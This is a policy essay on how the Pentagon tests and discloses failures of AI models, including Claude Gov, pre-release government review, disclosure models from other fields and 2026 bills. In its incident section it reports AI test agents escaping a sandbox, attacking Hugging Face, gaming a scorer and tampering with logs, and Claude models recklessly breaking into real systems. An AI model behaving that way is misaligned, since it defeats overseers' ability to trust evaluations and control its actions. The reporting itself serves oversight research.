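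Much of this argument is about how Claude behaves, so tests could inform it. The appeals majority worried about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly", and the share of legitimate military requests that Claude refuses would bear directly on that. Amodei's claim about autonomous weapons is also about error rates. Neither side has put such figures into the public record of the case. Lin noted that the Pentagon's file didn't discuss the department's ability to test each model, or why testing wouldn't reveal the drift and hidden biases that Michael feared.

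Testing could still miss a harmful behaviour that a developer had planted. If the behaviour appeared once in a million prompts, testers who tried 3,000 prompts would have about a 0.3 per cent chance of seeing it. At the hearing in May, the judges in the majority had called AI models unpredictable, and one said "This is a fundamental black box", as reported in Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. That description is fair, but it applies to every supplier's models. The government conceded before Lin that Claude's technology was no riskier in this respect than anyone else's.

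### What is known of tests on the military versions

The lawsuit revealed more about testing than any Pentagon announcement described here. Since March 2025 the Pentagon had used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers. Before approving each new model for operational use, the Pentagon and the cloud companies that host the models ran their own security tests and evaluations. They gave the model prompts that resembled real tasks and compared its answers with those of other models and of people. Anthropic only responded to requests and feedback, and did not run or supervise the tests.

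That arrangement is sound in outline, because the testers don't work for the developer and there is a human baseline like the one in the Maven comparison. The description comes from Anthropic's evidence, which the government didn't dispute. It omits the number of prompts, the scores, and whether any model failed. Anthropic also told the court that, apart from the disagreement over restrictions, government customers had given it only positive feedback about Claude's performance. Feedback reported by the supplier is weak evidence, and it isn't a test result.

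Developers publish far more about the public versions. A system card is a developer's published account of how it tested a model and what it found. The cards for leading models usually run to many pages and cover all four subjects below. Their obvious weakness is that the developer chooses the tests and marks most of them itself, but an outsider can at least read the results and dispute them. The last column is a judgement.

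| Subject | What system cards usually report | What is public about military versions | Do the public results carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | Tests of expert help with cyberattacks and biological weapons | No results | Mostly, if the underlying model is the same |
| Refusals | How often the model refuses harmful requests, and harmless ones | Fewer restrictions; no refusal rates | Badly |
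| Errors | Scores on questions with known answers, and rates of invented facts | That testers compare answers with people's; no scores | Only to similar tasks |
| Reliability as an agent | Success on software and computer tasks, resistance to hostile instructions | How many agents users have built; no success rates | Badly |

The commercial Claude's refusals are a poor guide to how the military version, Claude Gov, will behave, because Claude Gov lacks some of the protections. For the commercial model, Anthropic trains Claude to behave well, runs separate safeguards that can detect harmful activity and sometimes intervene, and requires users to agree to a usage policy. On Claude Gov, the separate safeguards only record a risk score for each prompt. They can't intervene, and Anthropic can't see the scores. The usage policy was also looser for Pentagon work, and by January 2026 it allowed offensive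 cyber operations and some intelligence collection. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce the two limits at the centre of the dispute.

Suppose the public version of a model blocks 99 of 100 requests for help with an attack, and separate safeguards account for 19 of those. A version without the safeguards would let 20 requests through, but someone who read only the system card would expect one. The Pentagon may want that for an authorised cyber unit, but it is a danger if a disaffected insider has an account. The public doesn't know who in the department reads the risk scores.

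Commercial models can also be too restrictive for legitimate government work. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency, used the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. A disease agency has good reasons to ask about dangerous germs, but a model built for the public may treat the same questions as a threat. Anthropic and its partners then adjusted the agency's access. OpenAI removed many of its usual restrictions on users for GenAI.mil but kept some safeguards, according to Parameter's *Military AI Race Heats Up as Pentagon Pushes OpenAI and Anthropic*. It is unclear which safeguards it kept.

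Tests for dangerous capabilities should carry over better to military use. Developers often run them on a version trained not to refuse, to learn what the model could do if someone got past its safeguards, and that version is closer to the military case. But extra training on classified material or access to military tools could give a model abilities the public version lacks.

Agents are the hardest case because their errors compound. If an agent gets each step of a task right 99 per cent of the time, and a mistake at any step spoils the result, it will complete a 20-step task correctly about 82 per cent of the time and a 100-step task about 37 per cent of the time. If unfamiliar military software lowered its accuracy to 97 per cent per step, it would complete the 20-step task correctly only about 54 per cent of the time. A success rate measured on public websites and ordinary code is therefore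 a poor guide to how an agent will perform inside a command system.

The 30-day target makes testing harder. The 30 days start when the developer releases the public version, so military testers without early access have at most a month to check the new model in every setting where the old one was in use. NSPM-11, the President's June 2026 memorandum on national security AI, ordered standard test methods, which might speed up the work.

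### Government testing before release

The government has also begun to examine some models before their public release. Executive Order 14409, of June 2026, called for a "voluntary framework" under which developers would give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. These examinations are separate from military purchasing, but they could produce evidence on the same dangerous capabilities.

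Commentators disagree about whether the framework is really voluntary. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, notes that the order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting" and that it sets up a government benchmark for deciding when a model has become dangerous. Just Security argued that the administration couldn't lawfully have required a licence without a statute authorising it.

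That month, however, the government used export controls against Anthropic's newest models, including Claude Fable 5, in what the Brennan Center (2026) called a "chaotic federal ban" on foreigners using it. Anthropic withdrew the models and restored them on 1 July. On 26 June OpenAI confirmed that, under government pressure, it would first release GPT-5.6 only to a limited group of organisations that officials had vetted (Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026)). In October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) described the result as a "de facto" licensing system. That seems right as a description of practice. A company can legally decline to take part, but the government can restrict its exports and is also a large customer.

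The administration finished the framework around the start of August but still hadn't published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Conner found it unclear who may see the framework and which models it covers, so the public can't tell whether it would cover a version built only for the armed forces.

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit group, requested the text of the AI testing framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and then sued. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) presents the group's side of the case. In September the group narrowed its request to four kinds of record, including the framework's text and its legal basis. On 30 October the White House cyber office replied that it had found 30 records, totaling 60 pages, and would not release any of them, even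 in part. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the refusal came despite an agreement between the two sides in September.

The government had to list the records it was withholding. One is a seven-page document dated 31 July, "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). Officials cited the exemptions for classified information, information that another law protects, and internal advice. The exemption for internal advice is an odd fit for a finished policy, since courts have generally held that it doesn't cover rules an agency has adopted and follows. The other two exemptions could still be enough to justify withholding the document.

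There is a reasonable case for keeping test questions secret, because a developer who knew them could train a model to pass. That doesn't justify withholding which models the framework covers or its legal basis. If officials won't publish seven pages of testing rules, they are unlikely to publish the test results voluntarily.

### What companies have disclosed about incidents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 26 August, OpenAI published a 37-page technical report, and two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published a 91-page analysis the same day (Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026)). According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the model mainly responsible was an internal prototype that the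 company never meant to release. System cards contained no information about it.

The outside analysis, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), reports that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately shared an unsanctioned message board. They spent days trying to get the scoring software to accept cheating, and some tried to tamper with logs. About 700 joined the attack. METR concluded that they mainly seemed to want to learn how the test was scored. This is disturbing for anyone who tests agents, including military testers, because a good score may mean only that the agents have learned to fool the scorer.

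For the inquiry, three investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI's premises and concentrated on one week in July. They stated that, apart from the redactions they noted, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions (beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026)). One reader of the report blamed OpenAI for "extremely restrictive terms" and wanted the kind of access that federal investigators have after a plane crash. The criticism is fair, since the company decided who had access and on what terms. Even so, six days is far more access than any outsider is known to have had to a military language model.

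Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic judged that the models had discounted signs that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment. Anthropic was assessing its own product, and it described no outside inquiry like METR's.

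Both companies had reasons to go public, as other organisations had been attacked and might have done so first. Even so, their disclosures compare well with the military record. Scored as generously as the ten military test failures, the reports on the Hugging Face attack cover at least five of the eight items of a useful test report: the version, the number of agents, the conditions, the severity and the corrections. None of the ten military failures scored above four.

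### Does any defence body publish the like?

None of the test-office reports, audits and allied documents described so far contains a comparable account of a language model going wrong in military use. Such an account may exist elsewhere, or there may have been no incident to report. The armed forces know how to write one, since the US Air Force has long published inquiries into serious aircraft crashes that give the causes and sequence of events.

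Anthropic, at least, can't supply the information missing from public reports. It can't read the Pentagon's prompts to Claude or the risk scores that Claude Gov records, so it could learn of a failure only if the Pentagon reported it. If an agent on a classified network ignored a restriction, the evidence would be in the Pentagon's logs, and only the Pentagon could decide whether to disclose it.

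## Which disclosure models could work for dangerous capabilities?

Intelligence agencies, air forces, road-safety regulators and software companies already report publicly on failures whose details could hurt somebody. Six of their arrangements cover most of the Pentagon's options. None was designed for military AI, and each has a weakness that would matter there.

### Dividing the information in two

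The simplest arrangement is a public summary with a classified annex. The annex contains anything secret and goes to people with clearances, while the rest is published. Congress allows this format for notices of waivers under the autonomous weapons directive. It costs little, and readers can compare the public text from year to year.

But officials can move a fact into the annex when it becomes awkward. The Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction (SIGAR), an auditor that Congress created in 2008, for years published figures on the Afghan forces' casualties, numbers and readiness in its quarterly reports. In autumn 2017 the American command in Kabul classified or restricted many of those figures, so they went into the annex. By early 2019 the command had also stopped assessing who controlled each district. Its assessments had shown the Afghan government's share of districts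 falling from 72 per cent in November 2015 to 54 per cent in October 2018. John Sopko, who ran SIGAR, complained that American taxpayers were being denied information the Taliban already had.

After a serious crash, the US Air Force normally holds two investigations rather than dividing one report into public and confidential parts. The first is a safety investigation, whose only purpose is to prevent another crash. Its investigators can promise witnesses confidentiality, and the Air Force may not use what those witnesses say to punish them. The Supreme Court ruled in 1984 that the Air Force could withhold such statements from Freedom of Information Act requesters. A separate accident board then takes its own testimony, receives the physical evidence, and publishes a report with an opinion on the cause.

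This gives the public a named cause within a year or so, which almost no other military arrangement does. Because the services have to record every serious accident, a commission set up by Congress could also add them up. In 2020 it counted 198 deaths and 157 destroyed aircraft in fiscal years 2013 to 2018.

But the published inquiry can be wrong, and outsiders can't compare it with the confidential one. The Air Force's accident board blamed the pilot for a fatal F-22 crash in Alaska in 2010, although the aircraft had stopped supplying him with oxygen. In 2013 the Pentagon's inspector general found that the board's evidence didn't adequately support its conclusion. And neither inquiry would start if an AI system mislabelled a vehicle on a test range, because the error would cause no damage.

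### Reporting each event

Since June 2021, the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, has required companies that make or operate automated vehicles in the country to report certain crashes. A crash counts if the automation was running at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. Without that rule, a company could leave out a crash because its software had handed control back to the driver a second before impact. The regulator publishes the data, with some details removed at the companies' request.

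The first data released under the crash-reporting order covered about ten months and listed 392 crashes of cars with driver assistance, 273 of them Teslas, and 130 crashes of more fully automated vehicles. Tesla had far more cars with driver assistance on the road, and they sent crash data back automatically, while some other makers depended on customer complaints, so the counts don't show that Tesla's system was the worst. The order doesn't require companies to report the distance their cars drive, so readers can't calculate a crash rate. Leaks about military drones also lack the usage figures needed to calculate a rate.

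A company can also leave information out of a mandatory report, but the regulator can then penalize the company. In October 2023, a driverless car run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street. Cruise left the dragging out of its first reports to the regulator, and in 2024 it agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty.

The aviation industry encourages people to report near misses in confidence because, while crashes are hard to hide, only the people involved may know about a near miss. In December 1974, an airliner flew into a mountain near Washington after a misunderstanding about when it could descend, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had almost made the same mistake and told their company, but nobody warned the other airlines.

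NASA has run a reporting system for aviation safety incidents since 1976, and it has received more than two million reports. The aviation regulator gave NASA the job because NASA can't punish anyone. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension. NASA removes the names and publishes many of the accounts in a searchable database.

Voluntary reports can't produce a rate either, because nobody knows how many near misses went unreported. Warnings also help only if somebody acts on them. After an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan airport on 29 January 2025, killing 67 people, investigators reviewed existing data on flights there since October 2021. They found 15,214 occasions on which a helicopter and an airliner had come within one nautical mile of each other horizontally and 400 feet vertically. In 85 of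 these, the aircraft were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet apart vertically.

### Counting and waiting

American intelligence agencies publish yearly totals for some of their most secret work. Since 2014 the Director of National Intelligence has issued a statistical report on surveillance, and Congress made most of it compulsory in 2015. For example, the report shows, without naming the targets, that the agencies targeted 89,138 foreigners abroad under one surveillance law in 2013 and 291,824 in 2024.

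Totals can affect policy. The report for 2021 gave a total of up to 3.4 million FBI searches of this material for information about Americans, which caused an outcry in Congress. The FBI had already begun to change its systems so that staff no longer searched the material by default, and it later added more controls. By 2024 the total had fallen to 5,518. Part of the initial fall came from a new counting method, but most of it was real, since the new method still gives nearly 3 million for 2021.

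But the totals didn't show how many searches broke the rules. A court opinion released in 2023 revealed that the FBI had misused the database more than 278,000 times. An agency that counts its own activity decides what to count, and it is unlikely to voluntarily report a category that embarrasses it.

In software security, researchers who find a flaw usually tell the maker privately and publish after a fixed delay. Google's Project Zero, which looks for flaws in widely used software, gives makers 90 days to fix a flaw, then normally waits another 30 days for users to install the fix before publishing. If the maker misses the deadline, the team publishes anyway. By its own count, it reported 376 flaws under this deadline from 2019 to 2021, and makers fixed 351 of them (93 per cent). The average time to a fix fell from about 80 days in 2018 to 52 in 2021. The deadline gives makers a reason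 to fix flaws quickly, though the improvement could have other causes.

In 2025 Project Zero began trying out earlier public notice of flaws. Within a week of reporting a flaw, it publishes the names of the maker and the product and the date the deadline expires, but no technical detail. People who depend on the product then know that a fix should be coming.

Delaying disclosure until a fix is available doesn't protect users who fail to install it. Microsoft repaired a serious Windows flaw in March 2017, after the National Security Agency had secretly exploited it for years. Two months later, the WannaCry attack used the same flaw to disable more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. Most of those computers had not received the update. A military unit whose drones still run an old model could be similarly exposed.

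### Seven ambulances at dusk

Suppose an Army target-recognition system labels ambulances as military vehicles in 7 of 140 trials at dusk. The observed error rate is 5 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 2 to 10 per cent. If the true rate were 2 per cent, only about one in 40 tests of this size would produce seven or more errors, and if it were 10 per cent, seven or fewer would be about as rare. If units using the system saw 200 ambulances at dusk, it would probably mislabel between 4 and 20 of them.

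Legislators, allies and the public all have strong reasons to want to know that the system mistakes ambulances for tanks, because the laws of war protect ambulances. This finding is also less useful to an enemy than most test failures. An enemy who knew about the error could use it to waste some American missiles or try to provoke an atrocity, but only by putting ambulances at risk. If the system instead mistook tanks for ambulances, an enemy could exploit that by painting red crosses on tanks. The Army should still keep secret the lighting conditions and images that caused the errors until it has fixed the fault.

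Under the six arrangements, adapted to cover a test result, each audience would learn roughly this.

| Arrangement | Congress | Allies | The public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary and annex | The full result | The annex, if officials clear it for them | What the summary's author chooses, perhaps "some errors with protected vehicles" |
| Paired inquiries | The published report, and the confidential one only by special arrangement | The published report | Nothing after a range test; facts and a cause if the system led troops to hit a real ambulance |
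| Mandatory reports | Seven errors, with version and date | The same | The same, without the 140 trials |
| Near-miss reports | An anonymous account | The same | That some recognition model confused an ambulance with a military vehicle |
| Yearly statistics | The total for all systems, with details on request | The total | The total |
| Delayed disclosure | The full result at once | The full result at once, if they use the system | The full result after a fix and retest |

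Yearly statistics would hide this fault. Suppose the services test 31 recognition systems in 6,200 trials with protected vehicles and record 62 errors. The published error rate would be 1 per cent, which sounds tolerable, but this average would conceal the Army system's higher rate. The services could avoid this by also publishing the number of systems whose error rate exceeded a limit, for instance "three of 31 systems were above 2 per cent". This wouldn't identify the three systems to readers, but a committee would know to ask about them.

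Delayed disclosure gives the public the most information, provided the retest is large enough. If the Army retrains the model and announces an improvement after seeing 3 errors in 140 trials, it could be wrong, because a system that still failed 5 per cent of the time would make three or fewer errors in about 8 per cent of such tests. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is now below 2 per cent, the Army would need 149 trials at dusk without an error, on the version that troops will use.

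Project Zero's deadline is harder to apply to weapons. When a software maker misses it, Project Zero publishes the flaw so that users can protect themselves, but publishing an unfixed weapon fault could endanger troops. The Army can, however, take a day to forbid units to use the system at dusk. A workable rule would give the programme 90 days to fix the fault or restrict the system. After that, the Army would have to disclose that a fault affecting protected vehicles remained unfixed and whether it had restricted use, but not the conditions in which the fault occurs.

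Allies need timely disclosure too. British officials must check that foreign AI meets British policy, and a public notice three months late would be little use to them if British troops already had the model. They need the version number and the conditions on the same day the Army gives them to its own units. The annex is the natural place for this information, as long as it is written for release to allies from the start, rather than submitted for permission later.

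The best combination here is probably an annex for Congress and allies, with delayed disclosure for the public. The statistics would still be useful because they would show whether faults were going unresolved for years.

### When the finding itself helps an attacker

Suppose testers examine a general-purpose language model before the Pentagon puts it on a classified network. They ask 80 volunteers with no special training to take control of a simulated power station. Half can use the model, and half can use only internet search. Twelve of the 40 with the model succeed, compared with two of the 40 without it. The model raised the success rate from 5 to 30 per cent, and the 95 per cent interval for the increase runs from about 9 to 41 percentage points.

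If this result were published, a criminal group would learn which model to steal or get an account on. It would also learn that the attack is feasible, which can save months of trying things that don't work. The group could use the transcripts almost as instructions.

A dangerous capability also can't be fully fixed the way a software flaw can. The developer can train the model to refuse or add a filter, but the capability remains for anyone who gets around these safeguards or obtains the model itself. Another company may also release a model that can do the same. The 90-day deadline is based on the assumption that a finding becomes safe to publish once the maker has repaired the product, but findings about dangerous capabilities may never reach that point.

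| Arrangement | Does it still work? | What the public could see |
|---|---|---|
| Summary and annex | Yes, if the summary has a fixed form | Whether the model crossed a set level |
| Paired inquiries | Only after an incident | The harm done and the general remedy |
| Mandatory reports | For Congress and a regulator | Counts, some months later |
| Near-miss reports | Only on a secure network | General lessons, after screening |
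| Yearly statistics | Yes | How many models testers examined and how many crossed the level |
| Delayed disclosure | For the people who can defend themselves | That somebody added safeguards, but not the method |

Some people have to know quickly even if the public doesn't. The developer is one, because it may be selling the same model to millions of customers. Power companies are another, because they could fix the weakness that the volunteers exploited without learning which model was involved. A notification list is therefore as important as a publication rule for this kind of finding, and the testers should draw it up before they start.

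A threshold statement can still be made public. It discloses only whether a model reached a level of ability that officials had defined in advance. Suppose the level is an increase of 10 percentage points on the power-station task. The volunteers' result was an increase of 25 points, but the interval reaches down to 9, so someone who wanted to field the model could argue that the test hadn't proved it reached the level. Officials have to settle how to treat such a result when they define the level. For a dangerous ability, it makes sense to treat the model as having reached the level unless the test can rule that out. If two people in each group had succeeded, the interval would have reached up to just under 10 points, so a test with 40 people in each group could barely support a statement that the model was below the level.

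A statement that a model is at a certain level means little unless readers know how that level is defined, and at present each company writes its own definitions. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a policy proposal, recommends a common hazard scale like the one for nuclear facilities, covering weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, with the levels published within six months. The Pentagon could also use this scale to announce that a model was at level two, without inventing its own definition.

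The Pentagon would also have to issue a statement for every model it tests. If it announced only the models that passed, people could infer that a model it didn't mention had failed, and anyone looking for a dangerous model to steal could use that to choose a target. Each statement should include the date, the model version and how much effort the testers made, because a dangerous model can look harmless after brief testing. It should also include whether the testers used a version trained not to refuse.

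Counts are safer than statements about named models, but only when they cover enough models. "Four of 30 models crossed the level" reveals little about any one model. If the Pentagon had tested only two models and reported that one had crossed, people would try to guess which. Under American law, companies that receive secret national security demands for customer data may publish the number of demands only in ranges, such as 0 to 499. The Pentagon could similarly use smaller ranges, reporting "0 to 4" until it had tested more models.

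Readers can't check the quality of testing from a statement or a count, so someone outside the department has to see the evidence. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects to accepting AI outputs "on the basis of institutional faith rather than verifiable evidence". The government's assessments of advanced models under Executive Order 14409 are classified. The Federation's notice *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026) describes a project to supplement them with independent assessment and published criteria for choosing trusted partners.

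Outside evaluators with security clearance could read the transcripts, rerun a sample of the trials and publish a page confirming or disputing the threshold statement. Much depends on the terms they work under, and the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill on commercial AI, contains several that would suit military testing. Its auditors would get unredacted records. A developer could require them to work on its premises and forbid them to copy anything, but it couldn't make payment depend on the result. Licensed verification organisations, which the bill would create to assess the largest developers, would have to describe any important limit on what they could see. That requirement matters most for secret work, because readers won't know to discount a confirmation based on only part of the evidence unless the evaluators tell them.

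Such people would be hard to find, because they would need a clearance, expertise in both AI and the hazard in question, and no financial interest in the developer or the programme. So few people may qualify that the same ones take part in every evaluation, and they would depend on the Pentagon to renew their clearances. Having GAO or a congressional committee appoint them would reduce that dependence.

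The evaluators could run the complete secret report through a hash function, which turns any file into a short string of characters, and publish the string. The string would reveal nothing useful about the report, but changing even one word of the report would produce a different string. If officials declassified the report 20 years later, anyone could use the string to check that the text hadn't been changed, though not that its findings were correct.

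### Objections

Some testers would say that publication, like leaks, gives programme managers a reason to plan easy trials. Considerable experience supports this worry. The Air Force keeps its safety investigations confidential, and NASA protects pilots who report near misses, because both believe that people would otherwise keep quiet.

Whether disclosure discourages testing depends on what the Pentagon publishes. Publishing only a count of failures would discourage it, because a programme can keep the count down by running fewer trials. Publishing the upper end of the interval for the failure rate would encourage more testing. Seven failures in 140 trials and one in 20 are both 5 per cent, but the interval ends at 10 per cent for the larger test and 25 per cent for the smaller one, so the programme that tested less would look worse. Ten trials without a failure would appear in the table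 as "up to 26 per cent" on the earlier method, which would give the manager good reason to ask for more trials.

This remedy is weaker for dangerous capabilities. A study of how much a model improves volunteers' success can report a confidence interval, but much of the testing consists of experts trying to get a model to do something it shouldn't, and an expert who gives up early reports that it can't. Publishing how many days the experts worked and how much access they had to the model helps somewhat. Paying the testers from a budget that the programme doesn't control would probably help more.

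The Pentagon's argument about combining harmless facts applies to statistics because subtracting one published total from another can reveal a single system's results. Suppose that in June the services report a combined 55 errors in 6,060 trials for 30 recognition systems. In September they add the Army's system and report 62 errors in 6,200 trials. Anyone can subtract the June figures from the September ones and learn that the Army's system made 7 errors in 140 trials. The services could prevent this by publishing once a year, always adding several systems at a time, and never revising an old total for a single system.

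Those precautions protect against deduction by arithmetic, but less well against someone with other sources, such as contract notices. Officials should expect an adversary to make some correct guesses, and ask how much worse off the force would be if a publication confirmed one. It may be much worse off if the publication is a threshold statement about a model that could help disable a power grid, so a count would be the better choice there.

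The hardest objection to answer fully is that rivals won't reciprocate. The United States would describe the limits of its systems while China and Russia published nothing. Something similar happened with nuclear weapons in 2010, when the United States announced that it had 5,113 warheads in its stockpile, after decades of keeping the number secret. Within weeks Britain announced a ceiling of 225 for its own stockpile, but Russia and China did not follow. The United States later withheld its figure for several years, then published it again. Britain announced in 2021 that it would stop giving figures for its operational stockpile.

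Disclosure probably won't persuade rivals such as China to disclose in return, but most of its benefits don't depend on that. Troops get a system whose faults somebody had to fix, legislators can argue in public about whether to buy more, and allies can decide whether to use it. China's silence does strengthen the case for leaving out exact rates, since a rival could use them and would never publish its own. If criminals could use a model's dangerous capability against anybody, it threatens the rival too, so a private warning might be worth giving even to a government that shares nothing in return.

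### Do the 2026 proposals cover military use?

By early December 2026, Congress had three serious bills on the most advanced commercial models. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), all three would have a new regulator in the Commerce Department organise evaluations and would let the government block dangerous models. The bills are aimed at AI companies, and none is law. The Pentagon's versions of the companies' models appear to be either borderline cases or outside the bills' scope.

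The FRONTIER Act gives the clearest answer, at least in its July version. Representative Jay Obernolte introduced that version as H.R. 9925, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Representative Lori Trahan has since put forward a revised version, without Obernolte as a formal sponsor. The July bill defines a catastrophic risk as a material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. It excludes any risk from "lawful activity of the Federal Government", so a developer's risk assessment could leave out dangerous uses of a model by the armed forces if those uses were lawful.

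Developers would normally have to publish a report on each new model, including the results of risk assessments. A second clause would let a developer that supplies a model under confidentiality for national security reasons postpone publication until it first supplies that model without such conditions. The Commerce Department would still receive the report on time, but the developer might never have to publish a report on a model built only for the Pentagon.

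The bill's incident rules have a different gap, because they depend on what the developer knows. A developer would have 72 hours to report a serious incident, such as losing control of a model, once it had good reason to believe one had occurred. The definition of losing control has no exception for military use, but Anthropic can't see what happens on Claude Gov, so it might not know of an incident there to report. The bill doesn't require the Pentagon to report such incidents. From 2028, Congress would get a yearly report of anonymous totals, excluding anything that could compromise national security. This is close to the intelligence agencies' arrangement, but the public would get nothing comparable.

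The bill does handle redactions well. A developer that redacted a published report would have to describe the kind of material removed, justify the removal, keep the original for five years and give the regulator the complete version. The Pentagon could adopt the same rule for its test reports without waiting for Congress.

The July bill would also let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, for up to 90 days at a time. The Office of Congresswoman Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) calls this the "exclusive means" by which any federal actor could restrict a model on those grounds. Since the definition of the risk excludes lawful federal activity, the Secretary probably couldn't use the power to stop a military deployment. Nor would the power apply to target-recognition systems, because the bill covers general-purpose models trained with more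 than 10²⁶ calculations. Software that recognises vehicles from a drone isn't general-purpose, and its training probably takes far fewer calculations.

According to Hashim and colleagues, the SAFE AI Act goes further in testing by placing government evaluators inside AI companies to examine models before the companies use them internally or release them. Its sponsors released a discussion draft on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) includes plans for incident reporting and greater transparency but doesn't mention military use. An evaluator inside the company would probably see the underlying model that the Pentagon later receives, but it is less clear whether anyone would examine it again after the Pentagon had loosened its safeguards and connected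 it to military tools.

The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. That could give developers a strong incentive to report faults early. But according to the hazard-scale proposal mentioned above, legal protections written for makers of military equipment can shield AI companies when their models fail. Unless the Act's final text deals with those protections, the incentive may be weakest in military work.

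Senator Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December (Targeted News Service). It would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model, with independent organisations doing the checking. In September, Schiff (2026) had called for "truly independent monitors within the AI companies" in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*. For military models, the main question is how the bill defines a release. If delivery to one government customer on a closed network doesn't count, a developer could supply the Pentagon with a model that hadn't been approved for release to anyone else.

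A less prominent bill from Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand would have the Pentagon set reporting rules for companies with AI contracts worth $100 million or more. Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, reports that these companies would have 72 hours to disclose national security incidents, such as the theft of a model, and seven days to disclose important vulnerabilities or worrying model behaviour. They would also have to disclose past cases in which a model evaded its safeguards or acted without prompting, and certify every 90 days that their information was still accurate.

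The bill would give military buyers something like the road-safety regulator's crash reports, which they need. But as Vincent describes it, the companies would report to the Pentagon and the information would go no further. Officials would learn about failures in the companies' laboratories, but the Pentagon would still decide whether to disclose failures on its own networks.

All these bills would also need sound test methods and workable definitions. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which comments on a framework proposed by OpenAI, warns that severe-risk evaluations, comparable transparency reports and outside audits rely on methods that don't yet exist. A duty to report "concerning" behaviour within seven days could produce many trivial reports or almost none, depending on how officials define the word.

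The annual defence act may be a better place for military disclosure rules than any of the AI bills, because the defence committees write it and the Pentagon must follow it. The Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026) urges Congress to use the 2027 act for this purpose. A short clause could require a threshold statement for each general-purpose model on a classified network and a yearly count of the models that exceed the threshold.

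The administration has so far relied on agreements with companies. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the Commerce Department's AI testing centre examine new models before release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026). In August Tucker reported in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (2026) that the two sides were keeping further safety measures secret.

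The White House accord signed on 29 September, a set of voluntary commitments, is more public. Six companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. An auditor with access to a company's safety teams could be the cleared outside evaluator that threshold statements require. But the commitments apply to the companies, not the Pentagon, and it is unclear whether the auditors will be able to examine military versions of the models or who will read their findings. A company could meet the deadline by hiring an auditor with no security clearance, who could examine every version of its model except the one on the classified network.
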